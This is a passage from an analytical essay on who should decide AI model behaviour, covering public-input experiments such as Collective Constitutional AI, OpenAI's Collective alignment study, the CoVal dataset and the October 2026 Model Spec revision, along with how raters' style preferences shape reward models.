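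The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, because a company that agrees to follow a panel's decision is still responsible for agreeing, and for how it chose the panel and worded the questions. A more serious problem for the public's claim is that a global product has no single public. A representative sample of Americans has no obvious authority over users in Kenya, and a worldwide sample would give citizens of most countries almost no influence over how the model discusses their own elections.

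### Asking the public

The public can contribute principles or judgements of particular responses. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tried using principles from the public in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). In Anthropic's original method, the developer chose the principles and a model applied them. Coyne describes a variation in which the principles are chosen by an outside group, whose claim to do so rests on being representative or on some other source of legitimacy. The model then applies that group's judgement to new cases instead of the developer's.

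A group can write principles in far less time than it takes to judge thousands of pairs of responses, and anyone can read them. But principles often conflict, and different model graders apply the same text differently. So people who agreed on a list might still object to how a grader used it, and whoever chose the grader would indirectly decide many of the contested cases.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) went in the opposite direction, collecting judgements of responses and using them to propose changes to the text. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, who could all read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where the ideal behaviour was open to dispute, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer and produced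 the fourth with GPT-4o.

Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their choices with it, OpenAI gave the text to a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, and had it rank the same responses according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

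If the 80% counts pairs of responses, chance alone would give 50% and kappa would be 0.6, which is higher than the agreement between researchers judging Reddit summaries. But the 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training used data related to human preferences, which probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the same model rank the responses with and without the Spec would show how much.

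To turn the disagreements into proposals, an OpenAI researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model searched for changes that would bring the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. Internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording makes clear that this permission covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, politician or party.

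OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have made the model more permissive. Many participants wanted it to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but postponed it until after more research and product work on safeguards.

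In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about preferences and had no authority. OpenAI had not promised to follow them, and it says proposals are less likely to succeed the higher up the Spec's order of precedence they go. The refusal on political targeting is defensible on the merits, because people judged each prompt in isolation and nobody asked them to consider what would happen if millions of people used the feature. That is also a reason to doubt that quick rankings could ever be enough to confer authority. A panel with real authority would need time to hear about such consequences, and OpenAI would have to commit in advance to accepting its decision. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

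### What a summary of public opinion leaves out

The survey focused on preferences that many participants shared. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same project to examine why participants disagreed. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

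In one of the invented prompts, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, the people who rated each criterion wanted the model to state a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold. A response might do both, but a rater who cares most about the objection and one who cares most about the tone will often prefer different responses.

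The researchers also released a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the hiring question, the criteria are that the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. The moral objection and the neutral tone are both left out. A developer who used this version as guidelines would have a coherent text, but it wouldn't cover a point on which participants wanted conflicting things, and raters would probably use their own views there.

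Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Averaging the ratings is part of the reason. If 80% of people rate a criterion at 6 and 20% rate it at −10, the average is 2.8, and the criterion can enter the summary as something the public wants.

In a follow-up with new responses, scores based on the criteria predicted a little over 60% of individual choices between two responses and matched the order of about 75% of pairs in the crowd's combined ranking. A public text can thus describe the crowd's average preferences fairly well but still be a poor guide to what any one person prefers, even when members of the same public wrote it.

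### The Model Spec of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. According to the news site Infobae, it did so because it believes the way a model responds should suit each user's preferences, which vary with language, culture and the individual, and which users show through what they say and the context they provide.

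Coyne leaves the choice of tone to the developer, while OpenAI now leaves most of it to the person in the conversation. Coyne's three roles all concern who should set a behaviour for everybody. When each user can have a different style, nobody has to set one for everybody, except as a default for users who have not yet expressed a preference.

OpenAI still wants uniformity on other matters. The model should approach questions objectively unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user would like to hear. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the changes on his blog thezvi, describes a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. Under the Spec, the model should give this user the same balanced account as anyone else. Raters with opposite politics would have to reach the same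 verdict on that response, but they would not need to agree on whether it should use bullet points.

Raters in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreed most often over length and detail, so a developer that stops seeking agreement on style would have struggled to get it anyway. But deleting a rule about style does not stop the reward model from learning raters' style preferences. If 60% of raters like lists and pick the response they prefer, a reward model trained on their pooled choices will favour lists for every user.

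A developer could avoid this by including the user's stated preferences in the prompt and asking raters which response fits those preferences better. Two raters with opposite tastes could then agree that a user who asked for short answers should get the short one. Because raters would be judging evidence of the user's wishes instead of applying their own taste, the developer could again use agreement between them as a check. For users who have expressed no preference, the developer could have raters compare responses of similar length and format, so that taste has less influence on the choice.

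Somebody still has to decide what counts as style. Earlier versions of the Spec had sections instructing the model to love humanity and be curious, and Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed them as style guidance. He thinks love of humanity is a value that belongs higher in the Spec. If he is right, OpenAI treated a question about what character a model should have as one that needs no common answer.

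OpenAI keeps the power to make such decisions. According to the company's account, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. People who are affected by a model but do not use it have no role in this arrangement. The Spec protects them through the values of minimising harm and care, which OpenAI has defined. OpenAI also wrote its own working definition of political bias, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), though Coyne would refer that kind of question to the public.

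The text also changes quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that a revision on 18 August, ten weeks before the October one, clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. Pooling ratings from before and after such changes mixes judgements made under different rules, so each rating needs a record of the guidelines in force at the time.

Anthropic also trains its models with a written statement of values, and CNA notes that the two companies' approaches are similar. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's five values are still rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened this difference.

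This contrast affects whose judgement raters and graders apply. A rule such as "do not infer a user's politics" leaves less to interpretation than an instruction to be fair-minded, which depends on the reader's idea of fairness. Coyne suggests that a language model gets its idea of what a principle means from the text it was trained on. If so, a constitution about character would rely more on the moral views of the people who wrote that text, whom the developer did not choose as raters or representatives. The same would be true of OpenAI's revision wherever it replaces detailed instructions with good judgement.
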